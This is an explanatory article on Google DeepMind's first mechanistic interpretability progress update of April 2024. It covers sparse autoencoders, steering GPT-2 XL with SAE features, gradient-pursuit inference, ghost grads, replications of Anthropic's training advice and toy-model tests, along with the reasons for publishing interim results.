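# Google DeepMind's first interpretability progress update (April 2024) and the case for publishing interim results

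## What the team published, and why it did not wait for papers

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its outputs in terms of the algorithms it learned in training. On 19 April 2024, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted a two-part progress update on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The summary post takes a few minutes to read. The longer post, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, contains seven short reports, which the team called snippets. Readers can take them in any order.

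The index page of Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* series lists the same seven authors for both posts: Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Tom Lieberum, János Kramár and Vikrant Varma. Conmy and Nanda wrote the snippet on steering a language model's output with sparse autoencoders. Smith wrote two, on replacing half of a sparse autoencoder with a search algorithm and on testing sparse autoencoders on toy models. Rajamanoharan also wrote two, on improving a training trick called ghost grads and on replicating some training tips from the AI company Anthropic. Lieberum wrote about using Google's Gemini Ultra model to explain what a sparse autoencoder has learned, and Kramár about accessing a model's internals in JAX, the machine learning library that Google DeepMind mainly uses.

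At the time, the team's main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It has since shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Google DeepMind now calls pragmatic interpretability.

The team published the gated sparse autoencoder, a new design, as a paper in the same month and did not include it among the snippets. The summary post only announced a forthcoming paper on a new architecture that seemed to be a moderate Pareto improvement, meaning that it did better on one of two competing measures without doing worse on the other. The team was still publishing papers, and it used the snippets for work it did not think was ready for one.

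### What a sparse autoencoder does

Every snippet except the one on software is about sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Any information the model has computed about the text so far has to be somewhere in these vectors, and interpretability researchers want to decode it.

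The vector would be easy to interpret if each number in it stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this ideal case for an image classifier, in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real neurons are often polysemantic, which means that a single neuron responds to several concepts with no obvious connection.

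A likely explanation is superposition. A vector of n numbers has only n directions at right angles to one another, but a model can store many more than n concepts if it gives each one a direction and lets the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference when two concepts are present together. If each concept is rare, that seldom happens, and the model gains more from the extra storage than it loses. The effect appears even in a tiny network that has to fit five features into two dimensions. The network keeps only the two most important features when all five are present most of the time, but it stores more than two, with some interference, when the features are sparse.

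If this is right, researchers need a way to recover the underlying directions instead of studying individual neurons. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda described the aim as breaking a model down into units that each mean something independently and that people can analyse in isolation. An SAE, one method for finding such units, is a small, separate network that researchers train to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction is called a feature, and the full set is called the dictionary. Many features match concepts a person would recognise, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

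The standard version has two steps, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write out as follows. An encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

A decoder then adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, to get the reconstruction x̂:

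x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are matrices of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in x. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

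loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of f (the sum of the feature strengths) multiplied by a constant λ that researchers choose. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE and usually a less accurate one. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. They also fix the length of every feature direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, without making the SAE sparser.

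Penalizing the sum of the feature strengths, rather than the number of active features, causes shrinkage: the SAE underestimates the strengths. Suppose an SAE has a single feature whose true strength on some input is 1, and λ is also 1. If the encoder outputs 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0 + 1 = 1. If it outputs ½, the error term is ¼ and the penalty is ½, for a loss of ¾. This is the minimum loss, so training pushes the encoder to output half the true strength. (For other values of λ, the shortfall in this simple case is λ/2.) The penalty doesn't increase sparsity here, since the feature is active either way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that scaling the strengths back up afterwards isn't always enough, because the same pressure can also make the SAE learn worse directions.

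L0 is one of two numbers researchers commonly use to judge a trained SAE. It is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For the steering snippet, the team trained SAEs on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. These had 131,072 features and an L0 of around 60, so on average fewer than one feature in two thousand was active at a time. Earlier work on a one-layer model had recommended an L0 of 10 to 20, but the team thought a higher figure was reasonable for a model as complex as GPT-2 XL.

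The other number is loss recovered. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They compare that damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Replacing GPT-2 XL's activations with the reconstructions from one SAE raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Replacing them with zeros raised it above 10. Taking 10 as the figure, the increases are 0.18 and 7.12, so the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss (1 − 0.18/7.12).

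That percentage makes the SAE look better than it is. A rise of 0.18 in the loss means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a sixth on (geometric) average. The percentage is high mostly because the denominator is so big, since zeroing the whole residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that point. Zeroing one sub-layer of a deep model usually does little harm. If it raised the loss by 0.5, say, an SAE there that raised the loss by the same 0.18 would score only 64%. The team explained this problem in a footnote to the ghost grads snippet, and for its larger models it plotted the plain change in loss instead. It was not fully satisfied with that either, because the plain change ignores how important the component is.

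### The team's reasons and its warnings

In its summary post, the team said it was publishing because it had a range of things that it thought would interest the wider community but that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". It did not define that bar, but it listed the kinds of material involved: promising first steps on larger investigations, write-ups of small investigations, replications, and negative results.

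Most of the snippets fit easily into one of the four kinds. The ones on steering and on replacing the encoder are first steps. The ones on ghost grads and training tips are replications, and the ghost grads one adds an improvement. Smith labelled the toy-model work broadly negative. Kramár's notes on JAX are engineering advice and don't really fit any of the four kinds. The team expected them to be useful even to interpretability researchers with no interest in SAEs.

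A first step can wait because it may lead to a paper, and the team hoped to turn the more promising snippets into rigorous papers later. A failed attempt on a toy model will probably never become a paper, so unless it is published informally, another group may well repeat it. Smith's stated reason for writing up the toy-model snippet was to save others wasted effort and point them towards more fruitful directions. In the comments beneath the long post, a team member defending the search algorithm from the encoder snippet gave a slightly different reason. The team hadn't invented the algorithm and thought it too early to say whether it was really helping, but was "spreading the word" because it was confident that the algorithm deserved more exploration.

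The team also warned that it expected to be wrong about at least some of the contents. It had tried, where possible, to state how confident it was in each result and to give the evidence, so that readers could judge for themselves. The individual snippets had their own caveats. The steering snippet opens by admitting uncertainty about how useful interpretability research, including SAEs, will be for AI safety. It later expresses doubt that its SAE was particularly good, because most of the features were dead, meaning that they had stopped firing and so could no longer learn. In the encoder snippet, Smith declined to recommend the new method as a drop-in replacement without a more careful study of whether its results were as interpretable.

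The summary post leaves out some of the qualifications, which is a weakness of this arrangement. Someone who read only that post would learn that steering with SAE features had worked in some cases and not in others, but would not learn about the dead features. The team also described its confidence only in words ("tentative", "early"), without probabilities, so it is hard to say afterwards how well the team judged its own results.

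### Where the format came from

The team modelled its update on the "excellent monthly updates" of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and credited them in the first sentence of the summary. Anthropic's team publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its series began with *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), followed by a second instalment in July. The updates became monthly only in January 2024, a few months before Google DeepMind's team published its own.

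Google DeepMind also took up some of Anthropic's phrasing. Anthropic had asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's "preliminary experiments", described in a few minutes at a lab meeting, and not like a mature paper. Google DeepMind asked them to imagine "an interesting idea shared by a colleague at a lab meeting", as opposed to polished research "we're willing to stake our reputation on". The requests are nearly the same, but Google DeepMind is franker about what its researchers have at stake, and it predicts flatly that some of the contents will turn out wrong, which Anthropic's introduction does not. Many of Anthropic's notes could be described in a few minutes, and some are only a paragraph or two long, whereas several of Google DeepMind's snippets have the length and the plots of a workshop paper.

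Anthropic seems to have first used the lab-meeting wording in that May 2023 update. Its researchers had published informal notes before, with other caveats. In January 2023, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* offered "a very preliminary investigation". Two months later, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) qualified its claims one by one. It tentatively attributed the effect under study to a training algorithm and added that the case was not completely airtight. Neither used the lab-meeting wording. That wording later appeared above a stand-alone note, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024), and it still opens Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, word for word.

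Anthropic gave two reasons of its own for publishing this way. Some of the material came from emerging research that the team expected to publish more about in the coming months, and some covered minor points that it was unlikely ever to write a paper about. The May 2023 update has clear examples of both. In one note, the team said that it was now concentrating on extracting features from superposition by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and that nothing had yet persuaded it that the results were the "fundamental truth" about a model. Five months later, it published a full paper on the features it had found in a one-layer transformer. Another note, by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, seems too minor for a paper. They reported that the data points in a toy model sometimes lay on two circles of different sizes, which they took to be a quirk of working in two dimensions.

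An informal note is also easy to correct. Ghost grads, which Rajamanoharan tested for Google DeepMind, first appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, where Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton described the method as working significantly better than the existing one. Anthropic has since added a line at the top of that note to say that the team's views have changed and to refer readers to the March update. Rajamanoharan's other snippet tested suggestions from the February update. Two of the seven snippets therefore tested ideas that Anthropic had published early, and Anthropic had already changed its mind about one of them.

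People outside the team have given further reasons for publishing interim results. Anthropic's alignment science team says that informal updates from the company's interpretability researchers, a separate group, inspired its own blog. It uses the blog for early findings that it doesn't think warrant full publication but that might help others working on similar problems. A commenter under Google DeepMind's long post valued updates from both companies for "organizing work in this space", a benefit that depends on other groups knowing what a lab is currently trying. The commenter especially liked getting short summaries and in-depth write-ups together. Google DeepMind's team did not argue in either post that papers are too slow for such a fast-moving field.

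## First experiments: steering a model and replacing the encoder

An SAE can have a good L0 and a high loss recovered without having found anything the model uses. It might pick out clusters in the data that help with reconstruction but play no part in the model's computation. Conmy and Nanda thought this quite likely before they tried steering, which offers a way to check. If adding a feature to the model's activations changes the generated text in the way the feature's apparent meaning predicts, the feature has some causal role. Steering was also a practical application they could study on a small model. They thought more ambitious goals, such as finding safety-relevant features, were probably out of reach at that size.

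### Steering with a single feature

To make a steering vector, researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, record the activations at one layer and subtract one set from the other, which removes much of what the prompts have in common. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the residual stream while the model processes a third prompt. Turner and colleagues introduced this version of the method in 2023 and used the prompts "Anger" and "Calm" to get angry continuations of "I think you're" from GPT-2 XL.

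Conmy and Nanda ran the activations for "Anger" through one of their GPT-2 XL SAEs, in which most of the features were dead. The model splits the word into two tokens, "An" and "ger". On "ger", the most active feature accounted for 16% of the summed feature strengths, and both the text that activated it and the words it promoted were clearly about anger. Conmy and Nanda added only this feature's direction, at the token "think".

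A large enough steering vector will disrupt almost any model, so the team measured both the effect and the damage. They measured the effect by sampling continuations and counting the share that contained words from a list of anger-related words. They measured the damage by adding the vector while the model read ordinary text and recording its average loss on the tokens after the steered ones. They didn't score the steered model's own output, because a broken model that repeats one token with high probability would get a very low loss. Varying the coefficient gave a curve of effect against damage for each vector.

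Google DeepMind reported that, by these measures, the anger feature was a Pareto improvement on the original steering vector, although it was only one component of the activations behind that vector. The feature was added at "think", where it can directly affect only the prediction of the next token, which the prompt already supplies. It can influence the words after "you're" only if later layers move the information to later positions. This supports Conmy and Nanda's view that the feature does more than make certain words more likely to come next.

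The evidence is still thin. At the setting that produced the most anger words, the team added the feature at a strength of 820, just over 30 times the value the SAE had given it, so the model was far from its normal operating range. The word list was also crude. Of the four continuations they printed from that setting, it missed one that begins "I think you're a fool" and counted one that calls the reader an idiot and then turns into a story about a package arriving at a house.

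### The wedding vector

Turner and colleagues had also steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings by subtracting the activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly". They padded the shorter prompt with spaces to make the lengths match. When Conmy and Nanda decomposed this vector, they could interpret nearly all of the strongest features, but few of those were about weddings. Others were for the words "talk" and "about", plurals, words ending in "-ly" and spaces. One space feature was slightly stronger than the strongest wedding feature (64 against 63). Several features also seemed to encode almost the same concept.

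They first built a vector from seven hand-picked features to do with weddings, talking about something, and "constantly", but it did much worse than the original vector. Next they used all the features the SAE had found, by passing each prompt's activations through it and subtracting one reconstruction from the other. This vector was notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. Their clearest success came from removing the directions of two space features from the original vector. That improved the trade-off between effect and damage, and it didn't require the SAE to reconstruct anything accurately.

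The hand-picked vector seems to have failed partly because it contained only features from the positive prompt. Subtracting the top three or five features that were active only on the negative prompt greatly improved steering. Conmy and Nanda could interpret the first few, which related to the subtracted word "constantly", but they couldn't explain why subtracting them mattered so much. They acknowledged that their measures might be at fault.

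*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) offers a partial explanation, based on a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of the features active on either the positive or the negative prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative ones, so a faithful decomposition would have to subtract them. An SAE can't do this because its feature strengths are never negative. It sets such features to zero and may also activate an unrelated feature that points in nearly the opposite direction.

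Mayne and colleagues found another problem with feeding a steering vector straight into an SAE. The vector is much shorter than a normal activation and lacks the components that all activations share, so the encoder's learned offsets outweigh it. A vector of zeros gave almost the same result, with the top feature at a strength of 89, compared with 95 for the real steering vector. They suggest that the two problems may account for the irrelevant features in the wedding decomposition. The missing negative strengths fit well with the failure of the hand-picked vector. The offsets are a less likely explanation, because Conmy and Nanda had encoded the two wedding prompts separately and subtracted afterwards, much as Mayne and colleagues propose.

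### How well SAE features steer in general

Conmy and Nanda took both of their examples from earlier work. Their one success and one mixed result show that a single feature can beat a steering vector, but not how often it does. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AXBENCH*, with 500 concepts at each of four sites in two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

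SAE features averaged 0.165, difference-in-means averaged 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. Difference-in-means is closely related to the original steering vectors, but it subtracts the average activation over 72 examples without the concept from the average over 72 examples with it, whereas the anger vector came from one pair of words. It is therefore a stronger baseline than the one Conmy and Nanda had beaten. A commenter under their post had predicted that averaging over more pairs would cancel spurious features and give better vectors, and the team replied that it hadn't tried this.

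The anger result is consistent with these averages, because difference-in-means beat the SAE feature on only about 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half. Wu and colleagues also caution that the SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. They matched features to concepts using automatically generated descriptions, which often miss higher-level abstractions. But steering got slightly worse (0.157) when they instead used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, so a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

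Being easy to interpret doesn't help much with steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, so of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better roughly 65% of the time. The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions, which improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among features chosen this way, the correlation with interpretability vanished. These results compare whole SAEs, so they bear only indirectly on the choice of features within one. Still, they suggest that choosing features that look relevant, as Conmy and Nanda did for weddings, does not reliably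 find the ones that steer best.

### Replacing the encoder

Smith's snippet on the encoder is about a different weakness of SAEs. An SAE does two jobs at once: it learns a dictionary of features, and it works out how strongly each feature is present in a given activation. Researchers can keep the dictionary from a trained SAE, throw away the encoder and find the strengths with a search algorithm instead. The team calls this inference-time optimisation, or ITO. For an activation x and a dictionary D, the task is to find the strengths α that

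minimise ‖x − Dα‖², with at most k non-zero strengths and none below zero.

Finding the exact answer can require searching every combination of features, which is impractical for a large dictionary. Matching pursuit is a greedy shortcut. It picks the feature direction with the largest inner product with x, uses that inner product as the feature's strength, and subtracts the scaled direction from x. It repeats this on the remainder until it has made k choices.

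Suppose there are two features, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = 2d₁ + 1d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The inner products are 2.6 for d₁ and 2.2 for d₂, so matching pursuit picks d₁ first and gives it a strength of 2.6. This is too high because d₂ points partly in the same direction as d₁, so 0.6 of that strength comes from d₂. Subtracting 2.6d₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which gives d₂ a strength of only 0.64. Matching pursuit finds the right features but returns strengths of 2.6 and 0.64 instead of 2 and 1, because it doesn't revise earlier strengths after picking a new feature.

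After every choice, orthogonal matching pursuit goes back and refits the strengths of all the features chosen so far by least squares, which in this example gives exactly 2 and 1. But the usual ways of solving least squares run poorly on the specialised chips that language models use, so Smith chose gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies published in 2008. It replaces the exact refit with one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and a simple formula gives the best step size. The step needs only matrix multiplication and reuses inner products that the algorithm has already computed.

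In the example, gradient pursuit also reaches strengths of 2.6 and 0.64 after two steps. The remainder is then (−0.384, 0.288). Its inner product is −0.384 with d₁ and zero with d₂, so one more step lowers the strength of d₁ from 2.6 to 2.216 and leaves that of d₂ unchanged. With repeated steps, the strengths would approach 2 and 1. With a real dictionary, each step normally adds a new feature while adjusting the old ones, so early mistakes shrink as the search continues. Smith's version also resets negative strengths to zero, because an SAE doesn't allow them.

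### Which dictionary is best?

Smith was mainly interested in ITO as a measuring tool. Comparing two SAEs normally means comparing their dictionaries and their encoders at once. If researchers use the same search algorithm with both dictionaries, any difference in the results must come from the dictionaries. They can also set the number of active features in the algorithm, which lets them test one dictionary at any L0 without retraining.

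Smith applied this to SAEs that the team had trained on a one-layer language model with different sparsity penalties. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when the search algorithm could use far fewer features. With only 20 features allowed, it beat even a dictionary trained for 20 active features. Smith got a similar result without the search algorithm, by keeping the L0 = 99 SAE's own encoder and setting all but its k largest outputs to zero. The team saw the same pattern at other sites and in larger models. This suggested that researchers should perhaps train SAEs to be less sparse than they want and make them sparser afterwards.

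Smith developed the snippet further in an appendix to the gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, published the same month. The L0 ≈ 99 dictionary was again the best of the standard ones, but Smith cautioned that it may rely on far fewer than 99 features. L0 counts every feature that is even slightly active, and standard SAEs tend to have a fair number of very weak activations. The best dictionary from a gated SAE, a design that can cut off weak activations, performed about as well with an L0 of only about 20 to 30. The advice to train at a high L0 may therefore apply mainly to the older design.

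The appendix also reports how much reconstruction quality is lost by using the SAE's encoder. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit generally improved loss recovered at a given L0, but much less for gated SAEs than for standard ones. Correcting a standard SAE's shrinkage (its underestimation of feature strengths) did not reduce the improvement as much as gating did, so shrinkage can't be the encoder's only problem.

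### The dispute over weak activations

A better reconstruction is useful only if its features are still interpretable. Smith looked at a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference between the two methods. He also plotted the strengths each method gave to one arbitrarily chosen feature. The strengths agreed closely where the feature was strong but were barely correlated where it was weak. He didn't know whether the weak activations were noise or a real signal that the methods detected differently.

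A commenter on the post guessed that ITO was mostly relearning the encoder and adding "some extra uninterpretable hacks for low activation levels" that happened to improve the reconstruction. The commenter suggested testing this by setting all strengths below a small threshold, such as 3, to zero for both methods and checking whether ITO still does better.

A team member was "pretty confident" that the commenter would lose this bet. The team had compared gradient pursuit with a method that used the encoder to choose the features and then optimised only their strengths, and gradient pursuit consistently did better. This suggests that it chose better features, at least for reconstruction. The team member added that a threshold would change little, because gradient pursuit rarely gives a feature a small strength. They were more suspicious of the weak activations in an ordinary SAE, because a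 simple encoder has difficulty filtering out interference between overlapping features.

This is a good answer to the claim that ITO only changes small values. It doesn't settle whether the features ITO selects are more meaningful, as the team member admitted. Neither side reported running the threshold test, and the team had not done a systematic blind comparison of interpretability, which it thought would take too much of researchers' time.

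O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when there are more features than dimensions and several can be active together, a standard encoder cannot always recover the right strengths, even where a better algorithm could. They also tested ITO on a small artificial dataset with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, ITO recovered the true strengths better than any other method they tried. When the dictionary came from SAE training, it did about as well as the ordinary encoder. They used a simpler search than gradient pursuit, which they say may have understated ITO's performance.

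Their proof still informs how researchers think about SAEs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) cites it and defines an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding, with an encoder that may miss the best solution. Sparse coding is the older approach, which solves an optimisation problem for each input.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 Small and had a language model explain the features and test the explanations. Features from sparse coding scored about the same as SAE features, with a median of around 0.6 out of 1, while an SAE with an extra layer in its encoder scored 0.83. This counts against the common worry that more powerful encoders will learn features people can't interpret. It doesn't resolve the dispute in the post's comments, because the experiment did not include ITO and the explanations were based on each feature's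 ten strongest examples, whereas the commenter was worried about the weakest.

### Later uses of the search algorithm

Other researchers soon combined the two snippets by using gradient pursuit to decompose steering vectors. This avoids the problem with the encoder's offsets but still doesn't allow negative strengths. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes one such project, from a training programme in which Nanda was the mentor and Conmy the teaching assistant. The researchers rebuilt a sycophancy vector for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini model from three SAE features. The rebuilt vector steered less effectively than the original, but it didn't turn the output into noise at high strengths as the original had. In two Gemma models they found no small combination of features that worked. They had more success with a vector for refusing requests, but warned that the result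 might not be robust because they had used 100 samples and a single model as judge.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) dropped the SAE altogether. Smith had restricted ITO to dictionaries from trained SAEs because of Anthropic's concern that a language model can't run a search algorithm on its own activations, so a dictionary learned with such an algorithm might contain features the model doesn't use. ITDA's dictionary consists of actual activations. The method goes through a stream of activations and uses matching pursuit to approximate each one from those already stored. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new activation to the dictionary. Each entry is therefore labelled with the prompt and token that produced it, but the label can be misleading. For example, one entry came from the token "a" but responded to offers of help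 with homework.

Building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs but worse than newer designs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues don't recommend it as a general replacement where SAEs already exist. It is more useful for models on which training SAEs would take too much compute. They used it to build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, when the largest model with publicly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

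## Replications, negative results and tools

Most features in the SAE that Conmy and Nanda used for steering were dead, a common problem in early 2024. Features die because the L1 penalty weakens them whenever they fire, and when they are off, ReLU's gradient is zero, so training can't adjust them. A feature that fires very rarely therefore has few chances to become useful. Anthropic reported that more than half the features in a very large SAE could easily be dead, even with the usual remedy.

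In that remedy, called resampling, researchers periodically find the dead features during training and give them new weights, chosen to explain inputs that the live features reconstruct badly. Jermyn and Templeton's ghost grads method instead adds a term to the loss so that dead features receive a gradient at every step.

To calculate the term, they run the SAE again with only its dead features, replacing ReLU with an exponential function. An exponential is always positive and slopes upwards, so even a feature that is off produces some output and gets a gradient. They scale the dead features' combined output to half the length of the error left over from the normal reconstruction, then measure the squared difference between the two. They rescale this number to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total loss. The gradient tends to raise the dead features' encoder scores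 until they fire again, and it turns their directions towards what the live features fail to reconstruct.

### Testing and repairing ghost grads

Rajamanoharan found that ghost grads kept features alive and worked better than doing nothing. But the resulting SAEs typically recovered less of the loss at a given L0 than SAEs trained with resampling.

To find out why, Rajamanoharan differentiated the extra term and examined its effect on each dead feature. The method fixes the length of the dead features' combined output, so when fewer features are dead, it scales each one up more, and that feature's gradient grows in proportion. Suppose 1,000 of an SAE's features are dead and each gets an update of size 1. If only one were dead, its update would be about 1,000. There is no obvious reason why reviving a feature should take a larger update when few others are dead.

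The fix was to multiply the extra term by the fraction of features that are dead. In the example, this reduces the update from 1 to 0.1 when 10% of features are dead, and from 1,000 to 0.1 when one in 10,000 is dead.

This may also explain an odd result from Anthropic. In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and said that fixing it made the training loss worse. Rajamanoharan saw the same effect with the original method, which kept improving as the period of treating all features as dead grew to 100,000 steps. The effect disappeared with the rescaled version. Rajamanoharan conjectured that marking every feature as dead had helped by shrinking the update to each one, which the rescaling already does.

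The team repeated many of these experiments on models ranging from GELU-1L, which has one layer, to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Rescaled ghost grads consistently beat the original and roughly matched resampling, particularly at an L0 between 20 and 100. Resampling did relatively better on neuron activations inside MLP layers (the sub-layers that process each token separately), while ghost grads did better on the outputs of those layers. This was puzzling because the outputs are only a linear transformation of the activations plus an offset. Rajamanoharan suggested that the training settings might not have been tuned well enough for each site, which would also make the overall comparison less certain.

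Ghost grads also had practical drawbacks. They made each training update 50% slower, although total training time rose by about 25% or less. Training occasionally collapsed when a feature wrongly marked as dead fired strongly and the exponential made its output enormous. Capping the exponential at one fixed this. The team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

### What became of ghost grads

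Anthropic was already losing confidence in ghost grads. In its February update, it called the method a big improvement for one-layer models but said initial experiments showed little difference on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that bug fixes and other changes had removed the benefit of several earlier interventions. By April, it was using neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training.

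Google DeepMind's team had a similar experience. Conmy wrote in a 2024 LessWrong comment that feature death didn't seem to be a major issue at the time, since the team's SAEs on Gemma 7B had little of it at any site except layer 27. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, the team's next large set of SAEs, had no separate loss for dead features.

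Later work kept the general idea of ghost grads but simplified the method. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced AuxK, a loss "similar to ghost grads", which trains a limited number of dead features, typically 512, to reconstruct the leftover error. AuxK drops the elaborate rescaling, usually has a fixed weight of 1/32, and adds only about 10% more compute. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) still uses the name "Ghost Grad" for an auxiliary loss with the same weight. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) used a loss of this kind and recorded at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 in any SAE.

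How much such a loss matters depends on the rest of the design. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that when the researchers turned it off, 54–69% of features died in standard SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but at most 0.1% died with an encoder that scores features by cosine similarity. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AuxK gives no gradient to features with negative encoder scores, whereas the exponential in ghost grads does. Anthropic, too, later went back to an extra loss term, a small penalty on features that don't fire, which it described in January 2025 as "extremely helpful" for reducing dead features.

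### Anthropic's training advice

Rajamanoharan's other replication tested ideas from Anthropic's February list, and the team adopted only one, which was to set beta1 to zero in Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating a network's weights. Beta1 controls how much each update depends on earlier gradients, so at zero the update's direction comes from the current batch of data alone. This typically improved the team's SAEs and never made them worse, so the team made it the default. By then, Anthropic had found that the setting no longer made a difference in its own training.

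Anthropic had also suggested letting the length of feature directions fall below one instead of fixing it at one. A useful feature should still grow to full length, because a longer direction needs a smaller strength, which reduces the penalty. This pressure to grow doesn't apply to useless features, so length might show which features matter. With a small amount of weight decay (a pull on all weights towards zero), the lengths did typically form two groups, which roughly matched other measures of usefulness. But the SAEs performed no better or worse.

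The other change was to remove the pre-encoder bias, the offset b_dec that the encoder subtracts from each activation. Performance got slightly worse with beta1 at 0.99 and stayed about the same with beta1 at zero, so the team kept the bias. Any difference has to come from how training unfolds, because the two versions can represent the same functions:

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

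In the April update, Anthropic went further and removed the limit on length. To keep the penalty effective, it multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Anthropic called this the most important change since its 2023 paper on a one-layer model. Rajamanoharan loosened the limit without changing the penalty, so that result isn't evidence against Anthropic's change.

The two companies' recipes still differ. Anthropic's April recipe also dropped the pre-encoder bias and set beta1 to 0.9. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs that Google DeepMind trained with beta1 at zero, directions of length one and a pre-encoder bias. Probably none of the three choices is essential, but the recipes differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.

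### Toy models with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Experiments on language models are also slow. Smith therefore tried SAEs on small models whose true features were known.

The first was the model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeezes a known set of features into fewer dimensions. An SAE trained to recover those features behaves differently from one trained on a language model. As researchers vary its size and sparsity penalty, there is a clear cliff at the true number of features, cleaner than any the team had seen in a language model. The SAE also usually recovers the features perfectly without resampling or ghost grads, so the toy model is of little use for studying how to prevent dead features. Smith found some harder cases by increasing the number of features per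 dimension, but wasn't sure how meaningful they were. The features are also purely abstract, so when an SAE misses one, researchers can't examine its meaning for clues.

Tracr looked more promising. It compiles programs written in RASP, a language based on the operations of a transformer, into transformer weights, so researchers know both the algorithm and the meaning of every dimension. But Tracr gives each variable its own dimension, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. Smith tried to create superposition by learning a matrix W that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, a method from the original Tracr paper. Every layer uses the same W and its transpose to read from and write to the smaller space.

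This constraint is artificial, but relaxing it is risky. If the model can learn separate matrices for reading and writing, it can control each fixed layer's input and how its output is used, which gives it enough freedom to compute something else. Even with the constraint, W often stretched one direction far more than the others in programs that choose between categories, which the original algorithm doesn't require. Smith thought the model was lowering its loss by making its outputs larger, and so more confident. The Tracr paper had also compressed a 14-dimensional model to about half that size with reasonably low loss. Smith wasn't convinced that such models still followed the program, because they sometimes made errors and the program is correct by design.

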